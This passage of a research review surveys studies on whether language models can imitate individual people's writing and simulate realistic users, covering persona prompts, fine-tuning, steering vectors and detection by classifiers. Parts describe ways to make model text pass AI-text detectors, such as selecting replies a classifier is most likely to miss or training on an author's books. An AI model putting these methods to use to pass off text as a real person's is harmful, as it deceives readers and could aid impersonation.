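The researchers then trained a classifier based on BERT, a small language model, to distinguish the models' replies from human ones. Adding the description made almost no difference for most models and sometimes made the replies easier to detect. Adding the ten replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding the earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Further training made the replies of several instruction-tuned models harder to detect, but it made those of some base models easier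 to detect.

With the description alone, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. The best combination for each model typically lowered this accuracy by about 10 points. Pagan and colleagues also had the models write 20 replies to each post and kept the one that a second classifier was most likely to mistake for a person's, which usually lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points. They put the final accuracy at 70% to 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Base models were almost always harder to detect than tuned ones.

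The classifier compared the models' replies with randomly chosen human replies, so it tested whether the models' replies looked like those of the platform's users in general. Even a score of 50% wouldn't prove that a model had matched any particular user, because it could have written like a different user from the one it was asked to imitate. But replies that matched every user would also match the users as a group, so a score of 70% or more does show that the model failed to match some users.

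Better prompts left some emotional differences between human and model writing. They made hashtags and emoji less useful for identifying model-written text on X, and average word length became the best clue on all three platforms. A score for toxic language remained among the best clues and rose in the ranking on X and Reddit, possibly only because other clues had become weaker. With the best prompts, most differences in word counts across 194 categories disappeared, but some models still differed from people in positive emotion on Bluesky and X and in negative emotion on Reddit.

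### Sounding human and saying the same thing

Pagan and colleagues also measured how close each reply was in meaning to what the user wrote. The table gives the median cosine similarity between the two. The "Best prompt" figures include further training where that worked best.

| Version | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.34 to 0.36 | 0.18 to 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Best prompt, one reply | 0.26 to 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
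| Best prompt, hardest of 20 to detect | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Best prompt, closest of 20 in meaning | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

(The paper gives slightly different figures in different places, hence the ranges.)

The prompts that made replies harder to detect also moved them further from what the user had said. Pagan and colleagues conclude that human-likeness and accurate meaning are competing goals, but the evidence for a conflict beyond this trade-off between prompts is weaker. Choosing the reply that was hardest to detect reduced similarity little or not at all, compared with taking a single reply from the same prompt. If the goals conflicted in general, choosing the hardest reply to detect and choosing the most similar reply should lead to the same pick less often than chance. The two methods picked the same reply 5% to 10% of the time, and chance would give 5%.

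A simpler explanation is that the examples and earlier posts led the models to write about other subjects. It is also unclear how similar a model's reply should be to the person's real one, because the same person might answer the same post in two quite different ways, and nobody measured how much those answers vary. Users also can't pick the reply closest in meaning, since they would need the person's real reply for comparison.

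### Four hundred everyday writers

A one-sentence reply has little room for style. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) used longer texts, which averaged about 310 to 580 words, by 400 people: 50 journalists, 150 writers of emails at the energy company Enron, 100 Reddit users and 100 bloggers. It tested six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and had to write that text. For comparison, four of the models also wrote from the summary alone.

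The researchers tested the imitations in several ways. In attribution, a program ranked the possible authors, and an imitation succeeded if the person being imitated ranked in the top five. In verification, another program judged whether the imitation and the original had the same author. The table gives the success rates for Gemini 2.0 Flash and, for comparison, the attribution rates for the authors' real texts.

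| Genre | Attribution, no samples | Attribution, five samples | Attribution, real texts | Verification, no samples | Verification, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 88% | 92% | 95% | 94% | 97% |
| Emails | 29% | 60% | 80% | 86% | 96% |
| Reddit | 19% | 36% | 90% | 53% | 66% |
| Blogs | 20% | 44% | 96% | 10% | 21% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can approximate a person's style in news and emails but struggle in forums and blogs. The success in news seems less impressive because the verification program accepted 94% of the news articles even when the model had no sample of the journalist's writing. Journalists tend to cover their own subjects, and every imitation had the same content as the original, so the programs could rely on topic. Judged by how much the samples improved attribution, the models learned the most about style from emails (31 points) and blogs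 (25 points), and the least from news (4 points).

Another test compared countable features, such as word categories and punctuation, with a profile of each author. Imitations of blogs did best on this test. On a subset of the texts, imitations by three of the models were closer to the right blogger's profile than to other bloggers' profiles 83% of the time, about the same as for the bloggers' own texts (82%). This is compatible with the poor verification result, because the imitations were still farther from the profiles than the authors' own texts were. A model can adjust its style toward each person's while all its imitations still differ from human writing in the same way.

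Most imitations also failed to pass as human. The commercial detector GPTZero classified 54% of Gemini's emails as human, and about 20% of its texts in the other genres. For GPT-4o, the figures were 17% for emails and less than 1% for everything else. GPTZero may be better at recognizing OpenAI's models, however.

Results with ten samples were about the same as with two. Samples on the same topic as the new text made attribution worse, lowering it from 69% to 36% for emails. Pagan and colleagues found that related earlier posts helped, but they added those posts to ten existing examples and measured whether the result looked human. Wang and colleagues replaced varied samples with similar ones and measured whether the result looked like a particular person. A narrow set of samples may show less of the range of that person's writing.

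Neither study compared how much a person's own texts vary with how much the imitations vary. In Nora's case, the studies' methods might detect that the imitations differ from her writing on average, but they weren't designed to detect that none of the imitations resemble what she writes on a bad day.

### Why a description may fail where examples help

Most persona descriptions cover a person's job, age and interests but not how the person writes. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested how much this matters by having a model rewrite 800 chat messages in the voice of invented people. Another language model judged whether each rewrite had adopted the person's style. By that measure, 3.1% of rewrites succeeded with no description and 5.5% with a 13-word description of who the person was. The rate rose to 43.5% with an 83-word profile that included writing style, and to 69.2%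 with a 280-word profile that had separate entries for things like capitalization, typos and emoji.

The longer profiles worked better mainly because they contained more information about writing. When Doan and colleagues compared two formats with the same content and length, the two did about equally well on style.

Even a good description of a person rarely includes numbers. "Careless speller" fits Nora, but it also fits someone who misspells one word in ten, so the model has to choose a rate and may exaggerate the habit. In Doan and colleagues' rewrites, greetings, slang and emoji were several times as common as in real users' messages. Messages became longer for people whose profiles called for long ones, but barely shorter for people whose profiles called for terse ones.

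One remedy is to describe writing habits more exactly. Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (*Back in Style*, 2026) wrote two versions of eight customer personas. One version used labels such as "hesitant" and "apologetic". The other set levels from none to high for eight features, including hedging, questions and words in capitals, and added rules against usual chatbot habits. The table gives the chance that two conversations by the same persona resembled each other more than two by different personas did. A model that made all its personas sound alike would score about 0.5.

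| Model | Labels | Levels and rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.42 | 0.41 |

With labels, most models made the eight personas almost indistinguishable. Levels and rules helped the OpenAI and Anthropic models but not Google's. (Scores can fall below 0.5 because two conversations by the same persona always involved different tasks, while a fifth of the pairs from different personas shared one.)

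The levels alone weren't enough. When Konnelly and colleagues removed the rules for GPT-5 Mini, about two thirds of the improvement disappeared. The generated text could also sound mechanical, with "um" at the start of sentence after sentence. And a level such as "high" is still less precise than a rate such as one word in forty.

Examples of a person's writing can include habits that a description leaves out, even ones nobody has noticed. Because a model continues the text it is given, a page of the person's emails makes those habits more probable in what follows, while a description of the person is written in someone else's style.

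But a few examples give only a rough idea of a person's rates. In ten replies of 20 words each, Nora would misspell five words on average. By chance, the number could easily be anything from one to ten, so she might seem to misspell one word in 200 or one in 20. Five samples of 300 words would narrow this range to between about one in 60 and one in 30. Five samples would still be too few to estimate her spread, because even if the counts followed a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the one calculated from those five samples.

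Wang and colleagues found that giving models ten samples of a person's writing doesn't work clearly better than giving them two. This suggests that too few samples isn't the main obstacle, and that the models probably aren't making full use of the ones they get.

Sampling at a temperature below 1 also makes random slips rarer, so even a model that had learned Nora's rate exactly would not have written like her at the temperatures used in these two studies. Suppose that every word has only one misspelling, again treated as a single token. At the temperature of 0.8 that Pagan and colleagues used, the model would misspell about one word in 100, and at 0.7 about one in 190. At the temperature of 0 that Wang and colleagues used, it would misspell only the words that Nora gets wrong more often than right.

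### Variety from many personas

Even if a persona prompt can't reproduce Nora's writing, a thousand different personas might still produce varied texts. Developers already create training data this way. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) tested the idea with 100 creative-writing prompts and 100 personas. Each persona had a short version, such as a PR manager, and a detailed one, such as a PR manager who knows about press releases for influencers.

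Repetition was measured by how far a program could compress the answers, since repetitive text compresses more. DeepSeek-V3's answers compressed by a factor of 2.36 without a persona, 2.30 with short personas and 2.27 with detailed ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, the factor was 2.77 without a persona and 2.71 with either kind. Personas therefore reduced repetition slightly, and the extra detail made little or no further difference. Asking Llama for answers about as long as people's reduced the factor more, to 2.57. Personas also made DeepSeek's answers more uniform in length, whereas answers from a population of different writers should vary more.

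However, this test was not very sensitive. Each collection contained one answer to each of the 100 prompts, so most of its variety came from the prompts. Researchers need several answers to the same prompt to test whether personas make the answers differ.

In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) collected answers from Gemma 4 31B with and without sets of five personas. On open-ended chat requests, the mean similarity between answers was 0.946 without personas, 0.864 with five personas chosen at random, and 0.798 with five that a program had developed to be as different from each other as possible.

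The five personas that gave the most varied answers were a poor sample of people, though. Moon and colleagues counted how much of their original pool of personas lay close to at least one of the five in a set. The random set covered 59% of the pool, and the most varied set covered 0.2%. They note that the personas that best represent a population need not produce the widest range of ideas. For persona-calibrated generation, this means more variety isn't always better. If real colleagues average 0, 2 and 10 misspellings, and a model gives them 0, 20 and 60, its output is more varied but less accurate. The study included no human answers to the same requests, so it can't show how much variety would be right.

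*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that richer persona descriptions made simulated people more alike, both in their behavior and in the models' internal representations. Longer profiles had a stronger effect on style in Doan and colleagues' study, but the added detail was mostly about writing.

In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) had Mistral-7B, a small older model, write on each of 100 topics using a child, a neutral and a PhD persona. For each text, they divided the number of distinct verbs by the total number of verbs.

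| Version | Distinct verbs ÷ all verbs | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 0.76 | 98.8% |
| Neutral | 0.82 | 100% |
| PhD | 0.95 | 100% |
| Human texts | 0.57 | not comparable |

The personas shifted the model's average in the expected direction, but even the child version had more varied verbs than the human texts. Length may explain part of that gap, because the human texts came from a separate collection and were probably longer, which lowers measured variety. The detection rates mean little, since the same detector flagged 76% of formal human texts. The child prompt also asked the model to explain something *to* a five-year-old, which an adult would still do in adult writing, so it tested simplicity more than imitation of a child.

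### Larger and newer models

Larger models were not always much better at imitating people in these studies. In Pagan and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 70B did no better than the 8B version. In Konnelly and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, but the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 0.02 behind. The company that made a model was a better predictor of the result than the model's general ability. Many of the models tested are small or more than a year old, so it is still reasonable to expect better ones to imitate people more closely.

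Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six leading models in December 2025 and January 2026. Each model received three Amazon reviews by the same person and wrote a new review of a different kind of product. An imitation counted as successful if its style embedding was closer to the person's reviews than the threshold that best separates real pairs by the same author from pairs by different authors. They also counted the sentences that models copied word for word under a simple prompt and under a more detailed one that prohibited copying.

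| Model | Successful imitations | Copied sentences, simple prompt | Copied sentences, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 38 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 13 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34 | 47 |

Much of Gemini 3 Pro's large apparent lead came from reusing sentences from the reviews it was given. People rarely repeated their own sentences. Gupta and Ishihara found only 58 identical sentences in all when they compared each person's reviews with one another. The detailed prompt, which also told the models to match features such as rhythm and vocabulary, made little difference to most of them and made Grok's imitations worse.

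The ban on copying may have made the imitations less faithful. People reuse their favorite phrases, and five of the six models reused an author's phrases less, on average, than the author did. With the detailed prompt, GPT-5.2 Pro's score for shared phrases fell from 0.29 to 0.10, compared with 0.33 between the authors' own reviews. A calibrated model would reuse phrases as often as the person does, in new sentences as well as old ones.

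These results are for prompts with three samples and a temperature of 0.7, and the models all have newer successors or competitors. They are still strong evidence that ordinary progress had not solved the problem by early 2026, because the task was easier than it could have been. The researchers chose the 100 most consistent writers from a pool of 2,144, and reviews by the same person were on average only half as far apart as the threshold allowed.

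Among those 100, the more consistent writers were also easier to imitate, with a rank correlation of 0.66 for Gemini 3 Pro and between 0.23 and 0.51 for the other models. Part of this correlation comes from the measure itself. If a person's reviews vary widely, even their next review will be far from most of the others, so a large distance doesn't always mean a bad imitation. The study would probably have excluded someone like Nora, who writes differently when she is tired.

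## Training models on people's own writing

Prompting leaves a model unchanged, so its usual style can persist whatever description or samples the prompt includes. Training on people's writing changes the model's word probabilities, but it doesn't always make the output harder to detect. In Pagan and colleagues' study, it made the output of some instruction-tuned models harder to detect and that of some base models easier. Much of the other work on this method comes from developers who need simulated users, models that play the person talking to an assistant.

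### Why developers simulate users

Developers have to test an assistant that books flights or handles returns by conversing with it, because customers leave things out, change their minds and give up. Hiring people for thousands of conversations after every change is slow and expensive, so a second language model usually plays the customer. In τ-bench, a widely used test, the simulated customer gets a written task, such as returning an air purifier, and the assistant gets access to a shop's or airline's database. A program then checks whether the database ended up in the right state.

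A customer who gives every detail in the first message makes this test easier. The assistant never has to ask for a missing order number or recover from a misunderstanding, so it can pass without being able to do either.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. GPT-5.2 was the assistant in every conversation. The table shows how the people's messages differed from those of GPT-4o, one of the simulators.

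| Customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

When the assistant asked for a name and ZIP code, one participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences, starting with "Sure!". It finished the task in three messages, while the participant took eight.

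The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. The simulators' tidy behavior may not explain the whole gap, because a participant who misreads the instructions can fail a task that the assistant handled well. In a similar experiment, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. It attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the customer alone, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated customers.

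Zhou and colleagues also tried to correct GPT-5 mini's behavior by prompting it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and messages with dashes rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people. The model's score on a 0-to-100 index of overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

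### Differences between groups of users

Seshadri and colleagues tested whether a simulated user represents some people better than others. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria worked through τ-bench shopping tasks with GPT-4o as the assistant. Simulated users were polite in 39.2% of their messages, and real users in 19.9%. Simulated users also asked questions nearly twice as often (18.8% against 9.8%).

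The researchers chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the assistant never completed in five simulated runs to tasks it always completed. This selection made the average simulated success rate 50%. The middle column below is the average gap, in percentage points, between simulated and real success at each level. All participants in the table were aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Average gap | Success rate |
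|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between US dialects was, even after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. Across all ages, the assistant succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, so no single simulated user can predict both rates.

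Simulation sometimes underestimated how often people would succeed. US participants succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks that had always failed in simulation. Part of this difference comes from the design, since a task with a simulated success rate of 0% can't have a lower one with people. But that affects every group equally, so it doesn't explain the gap between dialects.

### Learning the user's side of a conversation

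Companies train assistants to write the assistant's replies. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, reversed this to make a model called UserLM:

1. They took 343,951 real conversations between people and ChatGPT.
2. GPT-4o summarized what each person wanted in general terms, without the details.
3. They cut each conversation into examples. The model gets the person's goal and the conversation so far, and has to predict the person's next message. After the assistant's last reply, it has to predict a marker that ends the conversation.
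4. They trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on about a million of these examples.

The summaries are deliberately vague because a model given every detail tends to repeat them all. Starting from a base model also worked better than starting from an instruction-tuned one, which fits the evidence that instruction tuning moves a model's style away from people's.

| Measure | People | UserLM 8B | GPT-4o, prompted |
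|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages (0 to 100) | 94.0 | 94.6 | 74.4 |
| Average "human" score from the detector Pangram | 90% | 80% | 3% |
| Ending the conversation when the person did (F1) | not applicable | 0.64 | 0.01 |

GPT-4o, acting as the assistant on mathematics and programming tasks, scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but no people did these tasks, so 57.4% could be too low. UserLM also often added demands that weren't in the task, such as a particular name for a function, which can make the tasks harder.

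Training on chatbot conversations evidently doesn't carry over to every other kind of conversation. UserLM did poorly when Zhou and colleagues tested it as a τ-bench customer. It scored 62.0 on their similarity index, below GPT-4o's 71.2, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. Its messages contained almost twice as many order numbers and similar details as people's. The assistant succeeded less often with UserLM than with people, but they attribute this to UserLM's trouble following complicated instructions, not to realism.

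### TRACER: wording and decisions

Customers also gain or lose interest as a conversation goes on, and then buy or leave. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, trained a simulator on these changes as well as on wording, using customer-service chats from a mobile app. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first gave every customer message a likely reason and an intent score, from 0 for leaving to 5 for giving contact details. Training then had two stages:

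1. **Examples:** Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned from 6,312 chats to write a reason, an intent score and the customer's reply.
2. **Practice:** For each of another 1,728 chats, the model held eight conversations with a fixed assistant. A program scored them against the real chat, and training made the higher-scoring ones more probable.

Half of the score in the practice stage depends on whether the final intent matches the real customer's. Another 20% is for correct format, and 30% is for how the intent changed along the way:

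path score = exp(−(D + |T* − T|) / T)

T and T* are the numbers of messages by the real and simulated customers. D is the total difference between their intent scores after the program has lined up the two series, which allows one customer to lose interest faster than the other. Suppose the real customer's scores are 3, 3, 2, 1. A simulated customer with 3, 2, 1 has a D of 0 and is one message short, so the path score is exp(−1/4) = 0.78. An agreeable one with 3, 4, 4, 5 has a D of 7 and scores exp(−7/4) = 0.17. (The program also cuts the path score by 80% if the simulated intent hardly changes.)

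Annotators saw a real and a simulated conversation for the same customer profile and tried to pick the real one. They were right more than 98% of the time when the simulation came from general-purpose models, 61.8% when it came from TRACER after the first stage, and 49.5% when it came from the finished TRACER. Guessing would give 50%. They also marked what seemed inhuman. ByteDance makes the Doubao models, and the "Character" version is designed for role-play.

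| Reason | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Doubao 2.0 Pro | Doubao Character | TRACER, first stage only | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human imperfections | 96.6% | 98.8% | 93.8% | 12.2% | 3.0% |
| Too neatly structured | 43.4% | 50.6% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 17.0% |
| Too much information at once | 87.2% | 78.2% | 78.4% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Too cooperative | 81.0% | 85.8% | 82.2% | 30.4% | 27.2% |
| Out of character | 38.4% | 46.2% | 42.8% | 9.6% | 1.4% |

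Most of the improvement in reproducing imperfections came from the first stage, in which the model learned from examples. The score used in the second stage doesn't reward typos, but that stage had more effect on decisions. The share of simulated customers who gave their contact details rose from 12.2% after the first stage to 50.5% after the second, compared with 51.2% of real customers.

The 3.0% is a share of complaints, not a measured error rate, and nobody compared how many typos TRACER and real customers made. The annotators' instructions also listed typos and filler words as signs of a person. Annotators gave their reasons after guessing which conversation was simulated, and for TRACER they guessed wrong half the time.

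TRACER's overall average also hides differences within groups of similar customers. In these groups, its share of people giving contact details differed from the real share by 16.5 percentage points on average. Some of that gap is chance, because each group had only about five chats.

### The assistant role inside a model

Prompted models may remain helpful and orderly because training has made the assistant role their default. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this role in the activations of Qwen 3.5 9B, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They had the model write two reflections on the same real conversation, one as the user and one as the assistant, and subtracted the assistant's activations from the user's. They averaged this difference over up to 720 conversations. Both reflections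 cover the same topic, so the subtraction largely removes the topic and leaves a direction from the assistant role to the user role.

To test its effect, they added the direction to the activations while the model wrote:

h′ = h + α × |h| × v

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, |h| is its length, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. The model had to write a request to an assistant, with no instruction to sound like a user. With α at 0.3 in the most responsive layers, its requests became much shorter and more casual. Another language model rated their resemblance to real users' messages at 3.76 out of 5, up from 1.51. Reversing the direction lowered the rating to 1.05.

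The model also became readier to give up. When it read real conversations and predicted whether the user would quit, the share in which it predicted quitting early rose from 48% to 67%. It rarely got the moment right, with at most 5.9% correct at any strength. In simulated mathematics tutoring, the same push exaggerated some behaviors:

| Student's messages that | Real students | α = 0 | α = 0.3 |
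|---|---|---|---|
| Express doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Show a misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Contain a mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| Ask for clarification | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Misunderstandings came close to the human rate, but doubt and mistakes became far too common. When the prompt described a particular student's writing style, the push made the imitation worse, lowering its similarity score from 3.49 to 3.20. This may be because the direction represents users in general and so moves every simulated person the same way. The experiment is good evidence that the assistant role contributes to tidy behavior, at least in this small model, but removing that role doesn't make the model imitate a particular person.

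### Training on one author's books

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) trained models on one person's writing at a time. They first had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. The prompt contained 20 excerpts, a description of the author's style and a summary of what to write. For comparison, 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programs worked from the same material.

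The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained the copy to turn the description back into the excerpt. They left out the passages the copy would later have to imitate.

Readers compared a model's passage with a person's without knowing which was which. The 28 writers acted as expert readers but never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people acted as general readers. When judging style, readers also saw the author's original passage. The table shows how often they chose the model's version.

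| Model | Readers | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Experts | 29% | 27% |
| Prompted | General | 51% | 57% |
| Trained on the author | Experts | 74% | 58% |
| Trained on the author | General | 80% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which can make a preference look stronger than it is. For the experts' judgments of style, the ratio rose from 0.16 to 8.16. The second figure is the odds of choosing the trained model (0.74/0.26, or 2.8) divided by the odds of choosing the person (0.26/0.74, or 0.35). The experts therefore chose the model about 2.8 times as often as the person, not eight times. The table's percentages for prompted models come from the published ratios by the same calculation.

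Training also removed much of what made the text detectable as AI-written. Pangram identified 97% of the passages by prompted models as AI-written, but only 3% of those by trained models. Clichés explained about 16% of the link between a high detection score and the experts' dislike of a passage before training and almost none of it afterward.

The comparison favored the models, which were trained on an author's complete works, while the human writers received only 20 excerpts. The models imitated the author's style better than the writers did, but readers were never asked to tell a model's passage from the author's own, so the study didn't test whether the imitations could pass for the author's work. Published books are also a poor test of whether models can imitate a writer's mistakes, because editors remove most of them.

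### One ordinary person

The amount of training text made no clear difference among the 30 authors, but all of them had published books. Based on the study's prices, even the least expensive author's training covered nearly 900,000 tokens, though that may count repeated passes over the same text. Nora, the invented office worker, would need at least hundreds of 400-word emails to supply as much. Naous and colleagues suggest that starting from a general user model could reduce how much text each person has to provide, but they didn't test this.

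These studies also do not show that training reproduces how much one person's texts vary. Each author's model supplied only one passage, so variation between its passages can't be measured. UserLM matched the variety of words used by a whole population, which could happen even if no simulated individual varied like a real one. TRACER's entropy fell during its second stage, meaning it concentrated probability on fewer continuations.

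Chen, Xu and colleagues used a more suitable measure in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026). They used prompted models to predict the actions of 200 people on the video app Kuaishou, then divided the average distance between the same person's behavior in different periods by the average distance between different people's behavior. The ratio was about 0.29 for real users and 0.7 to 0.87 for simulated ones, so a simulated person differed from others only a little more than from themselves in another period. They compared actions such as likes and shares, but researchers could apply the same measure to misspellings or sentence length, and to trained models.

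In the same study, real customers often expressed strong negative emotion in service chats, while the models stayed mostly neutral or positive. Training on a person's writing can correct this only if it includes texts written in such moods. If one in 50 of Nora's emails is angry, a collection of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no angry email (0.98⁵⁰). A model trained on that collection would have to base its angry emails on other people's writing.

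More text would help with both problems, but it raises the question of consent. Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the authors' books but don't report asking for permission to imitate them. US copyright protects an author's wording but not their style. The researchers still argue that copying someone's books to train an imitator shouldn't count as fair use, and suggest that developers block imitations of individual authors other than parodies. TRACER's developers warn that a realistic simulated customer could help someone refine manipulative sales tactics. They removed names and contact details from their chats, but removing names offers little protection when a model is meant to write like one identifiable person, because the style can reveal who it is.
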